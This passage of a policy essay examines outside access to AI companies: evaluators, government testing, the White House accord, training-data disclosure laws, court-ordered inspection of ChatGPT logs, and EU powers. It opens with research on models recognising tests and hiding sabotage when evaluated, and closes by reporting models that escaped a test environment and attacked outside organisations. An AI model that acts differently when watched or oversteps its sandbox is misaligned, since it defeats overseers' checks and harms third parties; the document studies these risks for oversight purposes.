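Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real conversation picked at random, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. The models were better at spotting tests in which they had to carry out tasks as agents, which are the tests that matter most for sabotage.

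The study asked the models directly, so it measures what they can recognise, not what they notice unprompted. Anthropic's tools found unspoken recognition in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, which is closer to a measure of what a model notices unprompted. Newer models are probably better at both.

Even partial recognition can distort a result badly. Suppose a model would sabotage 2% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, an evaluator will see sabotage in only 0.4% of all tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests only makes the wrong figure more precise.

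One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Another is to look at what the model did when nobody was testing it, which requires the company's records. The need for those records is a strong argument for the newer agreements. Apollo Research will look for sabotage in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and METR will examine records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. However, OpenAI chose the run, and a training exercise can also look like a test to the model.

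### Government testing

Governments have their own testing agreements with AI companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also works with both companies.

OpenAI described some of the results in September 2025. It had given the British institute helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning text of its internal safety monitors, and the institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Combined with another technique, these flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Companies gain a good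 deal from this kind of testing because they get skilled testers at public expense and can fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

Government access can also change with the president. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order reviving a safety review that he had abolished 17 months earlier, according to PPC Land. A draft had proposed 90 days of access to frontier models, but after industry objected, the signed order cut the review to 30 days. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so nearly the whole review could fall in the last 20 working days before release, when the model may still be changing.

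### Cheaper access for researchers

Most researchers have no agreement with an AI company and use the same models as everybody else. Some companies help with the cost. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered credits worth up to $1,000, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research.

The number of trials a grant pays for depends on the test. If a short question costs one cent, $1,000 pays for 100,000 questions, enough to see a 1-in-10,000 fault about ten times. If the test is a long task for an AI agent and costs $10, the same grant pays for 100 attempts, which have a 99% chance of missing the fault.

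These programmes make black-box access cheaper but don't offer any new kind of access. Of the voluntary arrangements, they are the most like the free articles searchers got under First Click Free, except that the company decides who gets the credits. A researcher whose application fails can still pay for access, just as a reader without a free article could subscribe.

### The White House accord

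On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the Biden White House that independent experts would do some of the testing of their systems, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also signed the 2026 accord.

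The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "aims" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to Stan.

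The commitments are short and omit most of what determines an audit's quality. They give the auditor no right to see particular models, data or records, and they do not specify who pays or what the auditor must publish. Since each company does its own hiring, it presumably chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and negotiates access. The commitments set no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could meet the deadline with an audit at any of the four AI Assurance Levels, including one at which the auditor takes most of the company's claims on trust.

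Unless someone sets a standard for auditors, an AI company that dislikes one auditor's terms can hire a more lenient auditor. Publishers had no such choice with Google, because Googlebot was the only crawler that could put their pages in Google's results.

It is unclear whether the accord requires an auditor in the strict sense. Anthropic describes the promise as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and it announced METR's new access in the same statement. OpenAI also presents its agreements with the four evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord. These evaluators may learn more than a conventional auditor would, but they are answering selected questions, not checking the whole company against a standard.

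The accord also has no penalties, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls it "nonbinding". The administration does have something the companies want, which is its preference for working with them instead of regulating them. The vice president praised that preference when the administration unveiled the accord, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A company that broke its promises might give the government a reason to regulate after all. But the accord doesn't include that threat as a term, so neither a company nor an auditor who wants to report a breach can know what the consequences would be.

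### What a company would lose by stopping

The table lists the likely gains from each arrangement and the likely drawbacks of ending it. European law may change how these compare for companies that sell in Europe.

| Arrangement | What the company gains | What it would lose by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Expert testing and an outside result to publish with the model | The result, but not the right to sell the model |
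| Evaluators inside the company | Support for claims that outsiders can't check | Credibility, especially after a public promise |
| Government testing | Security expertise and a working relationship with officials | Some goodwill, and warnings about flaws |
| Credits for researchers | Inexpensive research on its models | Some of that research, since others would still pay to do it |
| White House accord | Favour with an administration that prefers not to regulate | That favour, with no set penalty |

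None of these losses is as severe as disappearing from Google. The most visible pressure so far has come from competitors. After Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. The agreements that OpenAI signed two months later gave evaluators selected models and records instead. Mowshowitz welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign, but wrote that they did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI has kept its evaluators and its customers, and the main consequence of falling short has been criticism.

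## Training data and chat logs: public summaries and court-ordered inspection

AI companies have less choice about disclosing their training data than about giving outside evaluators access to their models. The European Union and California require companies to publish a summary of that data. In a copyright lawsuit in New York, OpenAI has had to give a small group of lawyers and experts, who are bound to secrecy, access to far more, including 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

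### The EU's form

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form applies to open models too, and covers every stage of training.

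| Part of the form | What the company must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and overall data | Name, EU release date, any model it modifies, kinds of data, size within three broad bands, types of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact size, and the share from each source |
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its kind), and a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
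| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which kinds of data | Who granted them, and for which works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and a list of the main domains | Smaller domains, and all individual pages |
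| Users' data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | How much it used |
| Other sources | A description, for example of printed material it scanned | How much it used |
| Processing | How it respected site owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

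The list of domains is the most useful part for a newspaper. A company ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped a million domains must name 100,000 of them, probably including any national newspaper with decades of articles online. A village newspaper in 300,000th place will not appear, even if the company took everything it ever published. A national newspaper on the list learns that the company scraped its site, but not which articles it took.

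The Commission recommends that companies tell the owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they scraped them. Companies can decline.

The domain list also covers only what the company scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by a nonprofit. A company that took a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl can name the archive under public datasets and leave the newspaper's domain off the list. The newspaper can search Common Crawl's index for its own pages, but it won't know whether the company filtered them out before training.

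The form does not cover pages that a model looks up while answering a question either, unless the model is also trained on them. A newspaper worried about AI Overviews would therefore learn little from the form about this use, called grounding, which publishers can now refuse under the UK's rule.

The Commission left so much out of the required summary mainly to protect trade secrets. It requires the least detail about licensed data, reasoning that the rights holders signed the contracts themselves. That is reasonable if the summary exists only to help rights holders, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what data a model was trained on.

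### What the published summaries reveal

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the form into 242 checks and scored the five summaries they could find in January 2026. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored highest for transparency at 93%, while a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest at 33%. Microsoft answered a question in that document about whether it had trained the model on public data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not presented the document as a summary under the AI Act, so the low score does not show that Microsoft breached the Act.

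The training data summary for Bielik, a Polish model, discloses that it is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model and that its data includes Polish legal material and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. These details would help somebody choosing a model for a Polish law firm. However, the summary refers readers to other documents for its list of public datasets.

A company can get a high score without disclosing much. The form asks very little about licensed data, and Bria AI, which said it had trained its image model only on such data, got an A for usefulness. The scores mostly measure how well a company filled in the form. Only somebody with access to the data could check whether the answers were true.

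The large companies published later. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission could start enforcing the rule, and the company's summary for the older GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July. Under the Commission's notice, a summary is due by the time a model goes on sale. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, just after the rule took effect, it gave only a very brief description of the data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

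According to the GPT-5.5 summary, the model is not a modified version of an earlier one, and OpenAI trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. That is the form's top band, which has no upper limit. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six models in that band, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro family, xAI's Grok 4.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. The band therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI used slightly more text than the makers of SmolLM3-3B or ten times as much.

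By 2 August 2026, when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and could not find another 20 that it believed the law required. The lab complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it often couldn't tell which models a summary covered. Google had published one document for a "family" of models despite significant differences in how it had trained them. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for related models, and these summaries often differed in important ways.

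The Commission's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly and can fine companies that break the rule, but it will not check whether a company used a particular work. Google's labels for paywalled articles have the same weakness.

### California's law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. The law, reproduced in the State of California's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 topics that a developer must address on its website:

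- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, which may be a range
- what types of data points these are
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
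- how and why the developer cleaned or changed the data
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California requires some facts that the EU's form does not, such as when a developer first used its datasets. But it requires only a "high-level summary", with no list of websites. The law exempts systems used only to protect security, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

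The summaries so far are very general. OpenAI covered all its systems in one summary and named broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It said it had begun collecting data around 2018. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI also named broad groups. A novelist can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company trained a model on their novels, or even which models it trained on books.

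AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

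xAI makes three constitutional arguments. It says that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that forced disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague for a developer to know how much detail to give. California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product that help people decide whether to use it, so courts should apply a less demanding free-speech test. The state also says xAI has not identified any trade secret that it would have to publish.

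In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force.

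At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The trade-secret argument depends largely on the answer. If xAI's current summary satisfies the law, a rival could probably learn little from it, especially now that xAI has also published a European summary for Grok 4.5. xAI would have a better case if California could demand a named list of every dataset, because a rival could copy the list instead of searching for good data itself. xAI argues that even a partial list would help rivals.

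Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, thinks the case could weaken transparency laws across the United States, not just those covering training data. A law requiring companies to show records privately to an auditor would probably be easier to defend against trade-secret objections, because rivals wouldn't see the records. American courts already arrange this kind of private inspection in lawsuits.

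### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and the federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. The publishers say OpenAI infringed their rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

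In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. The publishers wanted to find their articles in OpenAI's training data. In autumn 2024, OpenAI let their lawyers and hired experts search the data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software), but did not give them copies. Authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to stricter terms. Their representatives would have to use a computer without internet access in a secured room.

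An expert in this position can search the training files for a distinctive passage from an article and record where it appears. The location matters because OpenAI used different datasets for different models, so the file or folder name helps identify which model was trained on the article.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by then. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but the original folder structure and some of the file names were lost. The lawyers said this made the recovered results useless for showing how OpenAI had used the articles, and that the experts had to redo a week's work.

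The publishers said they had no reason to think that OpenAI had done it on purpose. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested, and said the affected drive was meant only for temporary storage. The publishers had kept their working results on a computer that OpenAI controlled. An auditor could avoid this problem by keeping its results on a machine run by a third party, or at least by making encrypted backups.

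The publishers also argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. They have since accused the company of hiding for two years that it already had tools to find their content in its training data and ChatGPT's answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If that is true, the experts spent weeks building tools that OpenAI could have provided. The allegation comes from a request for penalties against OpenAI and is not a court's finding.

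### Preserving deleted conversations

Training data can show what OpenAI copied, but not how often ChatGPT repeated it to users. The publishers needed records of conversations to find that out, and OpenAI was deleting some of them, partly because users asked it to.

In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their conversations. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users and abandon "long-standing privacy norms". In June Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, rejected the objection. He suggested that OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, as *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating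 OpenAI in court* reports.

OpenAI's privacy objection had some merit, because the order affected a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and no say in it. But nobody can recover deleted records, and a judge can later order a company to destroy any it has preserved. OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, though it had to keep what it had already saved.

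### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The two sides then argued over how many of the conversations the publishers could read. They settled on a sample of 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. It told the court that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

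On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chat logs. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused in early December. Judge Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

The judges agreed with the publishers that even conversations that reproduce no articles could be relevant. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine in American law that allows some copying without permission. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. If many people ask ChatGPT for the day's news, that may support the publishers' claim that it replaces their sites, even if its answers never repeat an article word for word. Judge Wang also thought the conversations could help test OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated ChatGPT to produce its evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

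A search by OpenAI for the newspapers' names would also have missed any chat in which ChatGPT repeated part of an article without naming the newspaper. The publishers would have had to trust their opponent's choice of search terms.

Judge Wang relied on several safeguards together to protect users' privacy. OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing protective order (a court order that restricts who may see evidence and how they may use it) would keep the conversations confidential. The sample was also small. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI held "tens of billions" of conversations, and 20 million is at most 0.1% of that. She found that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy would still be at risk.

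OpenAI told Judge Stein that the magistrate judge should have chosen the option that burdened users' privacy least. He replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring her to do so. He also held that she had given adequate reasons for ordering the full sample, even though she had not explained why she rejected the search, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

These safeguards reduce the risk to users but do not remove it. Software can delete names and email addresses, but a user who described an unusual illness and a small home town might still be recognisable. The protective order is essential because it limits the number of people who could recognise them.

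In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million records of ChatGPT's output, along with parts of its president's journal. These records predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was installed could understate how much the model had memorised. An auditor who studies logs therefore has reason to ask which safeguards were running when they were recorded.

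### What the inspection found

In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI disclosed that its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI said the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the brief. At the same rate, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 such cases. Neither figure includes close paraphrases.

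The publishers needed the whole sample because they could not have calculated a rate themselves, or checked OpenAI's, using only the conversations that OpenAI's own search had found.

OpenAI also said in the brief that it had not bypassed paywalls, had filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist, and had used Common Crawl's copies of web pages. Readers of its public summaries could not test these claims, but the publishers' experts could at least test the one about the blocklist by searching the training data for articles it should have removed.

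Internal messages showed what an executive expected AI products to do to publishers, which training data and chat logs could not have shown. In records unsealed in September 2026, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*.

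Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide important questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November, so the court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

### Parts of the procedure that auditors could use

The court first limits who can see the evidence. The publishers' lawyers and experts can inspect OpenAI's conversations under rules that include an "attorneys' eyes only" category, which normally excludes a company's own staff. American protective orders commonly require each side to name its experts before they see such material, so the other side can object if, for example, an expert also works for a competitor. A similar rule would let a second group of experts check METR's reading of the evidence that Anthropic kept from the public, without giving that evidence to competitors.

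A protective order is stronger than a private confidentiality agreement because a judge can punish anyone who breaks it. That protects the company and gives the judge a reason to allow access that would otherwise be too risky.

The controlled machine and the sample each limit how much sensitive material leaves the company. The machine lets experts search a huge dataset without taking a copy. The sample gives them enough conversations to measure a rate without exposing every ChatGPT user, and removing identifying details protects the users it does include. But the company still holds the originals, and OpenAI presumably drew the sample and removed the details itself. An auditor who borrowed the method would want to watch the sample being drawn or choose the random numbers used to draw it.

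When OpenAI offered a search in place of the full sample, the publishers could ask a judge with power over both sides to decide. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has no judge to ask and can only complain or leave. Courts are slow, however. Judge Wang's first order on the 20 million conversations came almost two years after the Times sued, and the appeal to Judge Stein took another two months. An auditor who has to assess a model before its release would need someone who could settle disputes within days.

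### Limits of access through a lawsuit

The publishers got this access to prove copyright infringement, and protective orders usually forbid using the evidence for anything else. An expert who found instructions for making a weapon in the training data, or a conversation in which ChatGPT deceived a user, would have no general right to report it. A safety researcher also couldn't demand the same access without a legal claim of their own.

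Most of the findings also remain secret. OpenAI filed its full October brief under seal, and the public version is redacted. Readers know that OpenAI's expert found 24 copied passages, but they can't examine the conversations or repeat the count.

Protective orders typically require the parties to return or destroy confidential material when a case ends. A settlement could therefore end the inspection before any court has said publicly what the evidence shows. The experts would also have no right to examine OpenAI's next model.

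## Access required by European Union law

The publishers had to sue OpenAI to see its chat logs. Two European laws provide access without a lawsuit. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 lets researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand documents from AI companies and examine their models.

### When platforms shared data voluntarily

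Social media companies once voluntarily gave researchers a good deal of data. CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists used it to show that right-wing commentators often drew the most reactions, and Facebook complained that this picture was misleading. The company, now called Meta, broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped taking new users in 2022 and closed the tool in August 2024. Its replacement is open to academics and nonprofit researchers but not to most newsrooms.

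From 2021, Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. It ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and a package large enough to replace it cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

The closure of these two schemes shows that a company can end voluntary access when the research becomes embarrassing or the data becomes valuable. AI companies could end their agreements with METR and Apollo Research for the same reasons. The closures did not prompt the DSA, which the EU had already passed.

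### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that people can already see on the service, such as public posts and the number of times users shared them. A researcher may need millions of these posts in a form that software can process. Researchers apply directly to the company and need not work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them and keep the data secure.

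Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company holds, such as records of what its software recommended to different users or results of experiments with new features. To get this data, researchers must persuade a regulator that their project will help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU or judge what the company is doing about one. Such risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, health, elections or public security. The detailed rules for this access took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*.

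### How an application works

Suppose a team at the University of Vienna wants to know how often Google's AI Overviews link to local newspapers. The team applies through an online portal that the European Commission launched with the rules and describes in *Delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on the application because Google's European headquarters is in Dublin, but the team can ask the Austrian coordinator for an initial assessment.

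The Irish regulator vets the applicants as well as the project. Applicants must belong to an independent research institution and have no commercial ties, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025). They must also disclose their funding, explain how they will protect personal information and promise to publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the data must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate. The Vienna team could probably justify a count of links to each newspaper, but not a list of every search Austrians had made. If the data is sensitive, the regulator can require the team to work inside a secure computer system instead of taking a copy, much as the publishers' experts did when they searched OpenAI's training data.

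The regulator then sends Google a formal request. Google has 15 days to ask for a change. The only grounds are that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Google must also propose another way to give the researchers what they need. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

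A company that claims confidentiality under Article 40 must therefore offer a substitute, and a regulator judges whether it is good enough. When METR assessed Anthropic, Anthropic alone decided which non-public information to cut from the report. However, the DSA procedure is too slow for testing before a release. Its two 15-day periods add up to about a month, so one dispute could outlast the last 20 business days before a model goes on sale.

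The ban on commercial ties also excludes some useful critics. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by Cohere employees, who would probably have failed the test.

### Results so far

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under the DSA. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: the deceptive "blue checkmark", an inadequate public record of advertisements, and the failure to give researchers access to public data. Researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and X's own application process was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the problem.

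The fine shows that the Commission will punish a large company for obstructing researchers. But it concerned only public data under paragraph 12, so it gives little indication of how the Commission would handle a company that refused a vetted researcher.

Vetted access is newer and has produced less. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with regulators, found that "significant barriers remain in practice". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm the variety of the news media by taking clicks from news sites. The UK's competition regulator made Google give publishers their own click data, but each publisher sees only its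 own sites, while a vetted researcher could compare hundreds of sites.

### What researchers could ask about ChatGPT

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". It is unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

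On the narrow reading, a vetted researcher could ask how ChatGPT chooses and ranks the sources it cites, or how often it sent people to unreliable sites before an election. On the broad reading, a psychiatrist could ask for anonymised conversations in which teenagers discussed self-harm. OpenAI would presumably object on privacy grounds, as it did in New York, but Article 40 doesn't list users' privacy among the reasons a company can give for objecting. The regulator deals with privacy when it sets the terms of access.

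Paragraph 12 will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for X, where posts are visible to everybody. ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, so few of its answers are public.

The DSA will also require OpenAI to pay an independent firm, at least once a year, to audit its compliance with the Act. OpenAI must give the firm the data, access to premises and answers it needs, and must publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information. The White House accord also calls for outside auditors but gives them none of these rights. However, the DSA audit checks compliance with rules written for platforms and search engines. An auditor might ask whether OpenAI had assessed ChatGPT's effect on elections, but would have little reason to check whether an unreleased model could sabotage OpenAI's research.

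An unreleased model has no public users, so the Digital Services Act does not cover it, however dangerous it is. The AI Act comes closer to covering it.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act requires companies to keep technical documents about their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that make the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the use of a model in large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office.

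Under Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can demand a company's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may talk to the company before the Commission makes a demand, and a panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make one.

If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API (an interface that software uses to send prompts to a model) or by other technical means, "including source code".

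Source code contains the instructions for training and running a model, but not its weights. An expert with only the code could see how the company filters dangerous requests but could not examine the model's activations. The law firm CMS reports that a draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the computers that run the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company might dispute a demand for its weights, but the Act's phrase about other technical means looks broad enough to include them.

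The European Commission can choose its experts from the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of every AI company. The Commission pays them for work that the AI Office requests. A company therefore can't replace a strict expert with a more lenient one.

### What a company risks by refusing

The Commission can fine a company that breaks its duties, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on sale before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

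Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the Commission can also remove a model from the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI advisory council, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that fines are the limit of the Commission's powers. An open letter from several campaign groups includes "market removal" among the steps the Commission should be ready to take, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

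The Act's wording supports the campaigners. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores the request can be fined. But Scannell has a point about the practical effect, because the Commission can't switch off a model that runs on servers in America, whereas Google could remove a page from its own index without anyone's cooperation.

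### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, but it doesn't require them to let outsiders do it. The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. Most leading Western AI companies signed the Code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

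A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip this step if the company searched early, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

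Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Testing a slightly modified model from scratch would waste the time of scarce experts, and assessing some risks, such as biological weapons, requires skills that few organisations have. But the company judges for itself whether a model is "similarly safe", and any risk it missed in the first model may also be present in the second.

After a model goes on sale, signatories also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists. The Code includes something like a same-version rule because it specifies the version on the market.

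The AI Office is developing a scoring system to judge whether evaluators are qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the subject and be free of the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. When the AI Office presented the system to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, participants asked for changes to how it would score financial and managerial independence. The system is still a proposal, but a published score would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator and present the result as independent.

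### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, as MLex reported in September. Most attention since then has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing.

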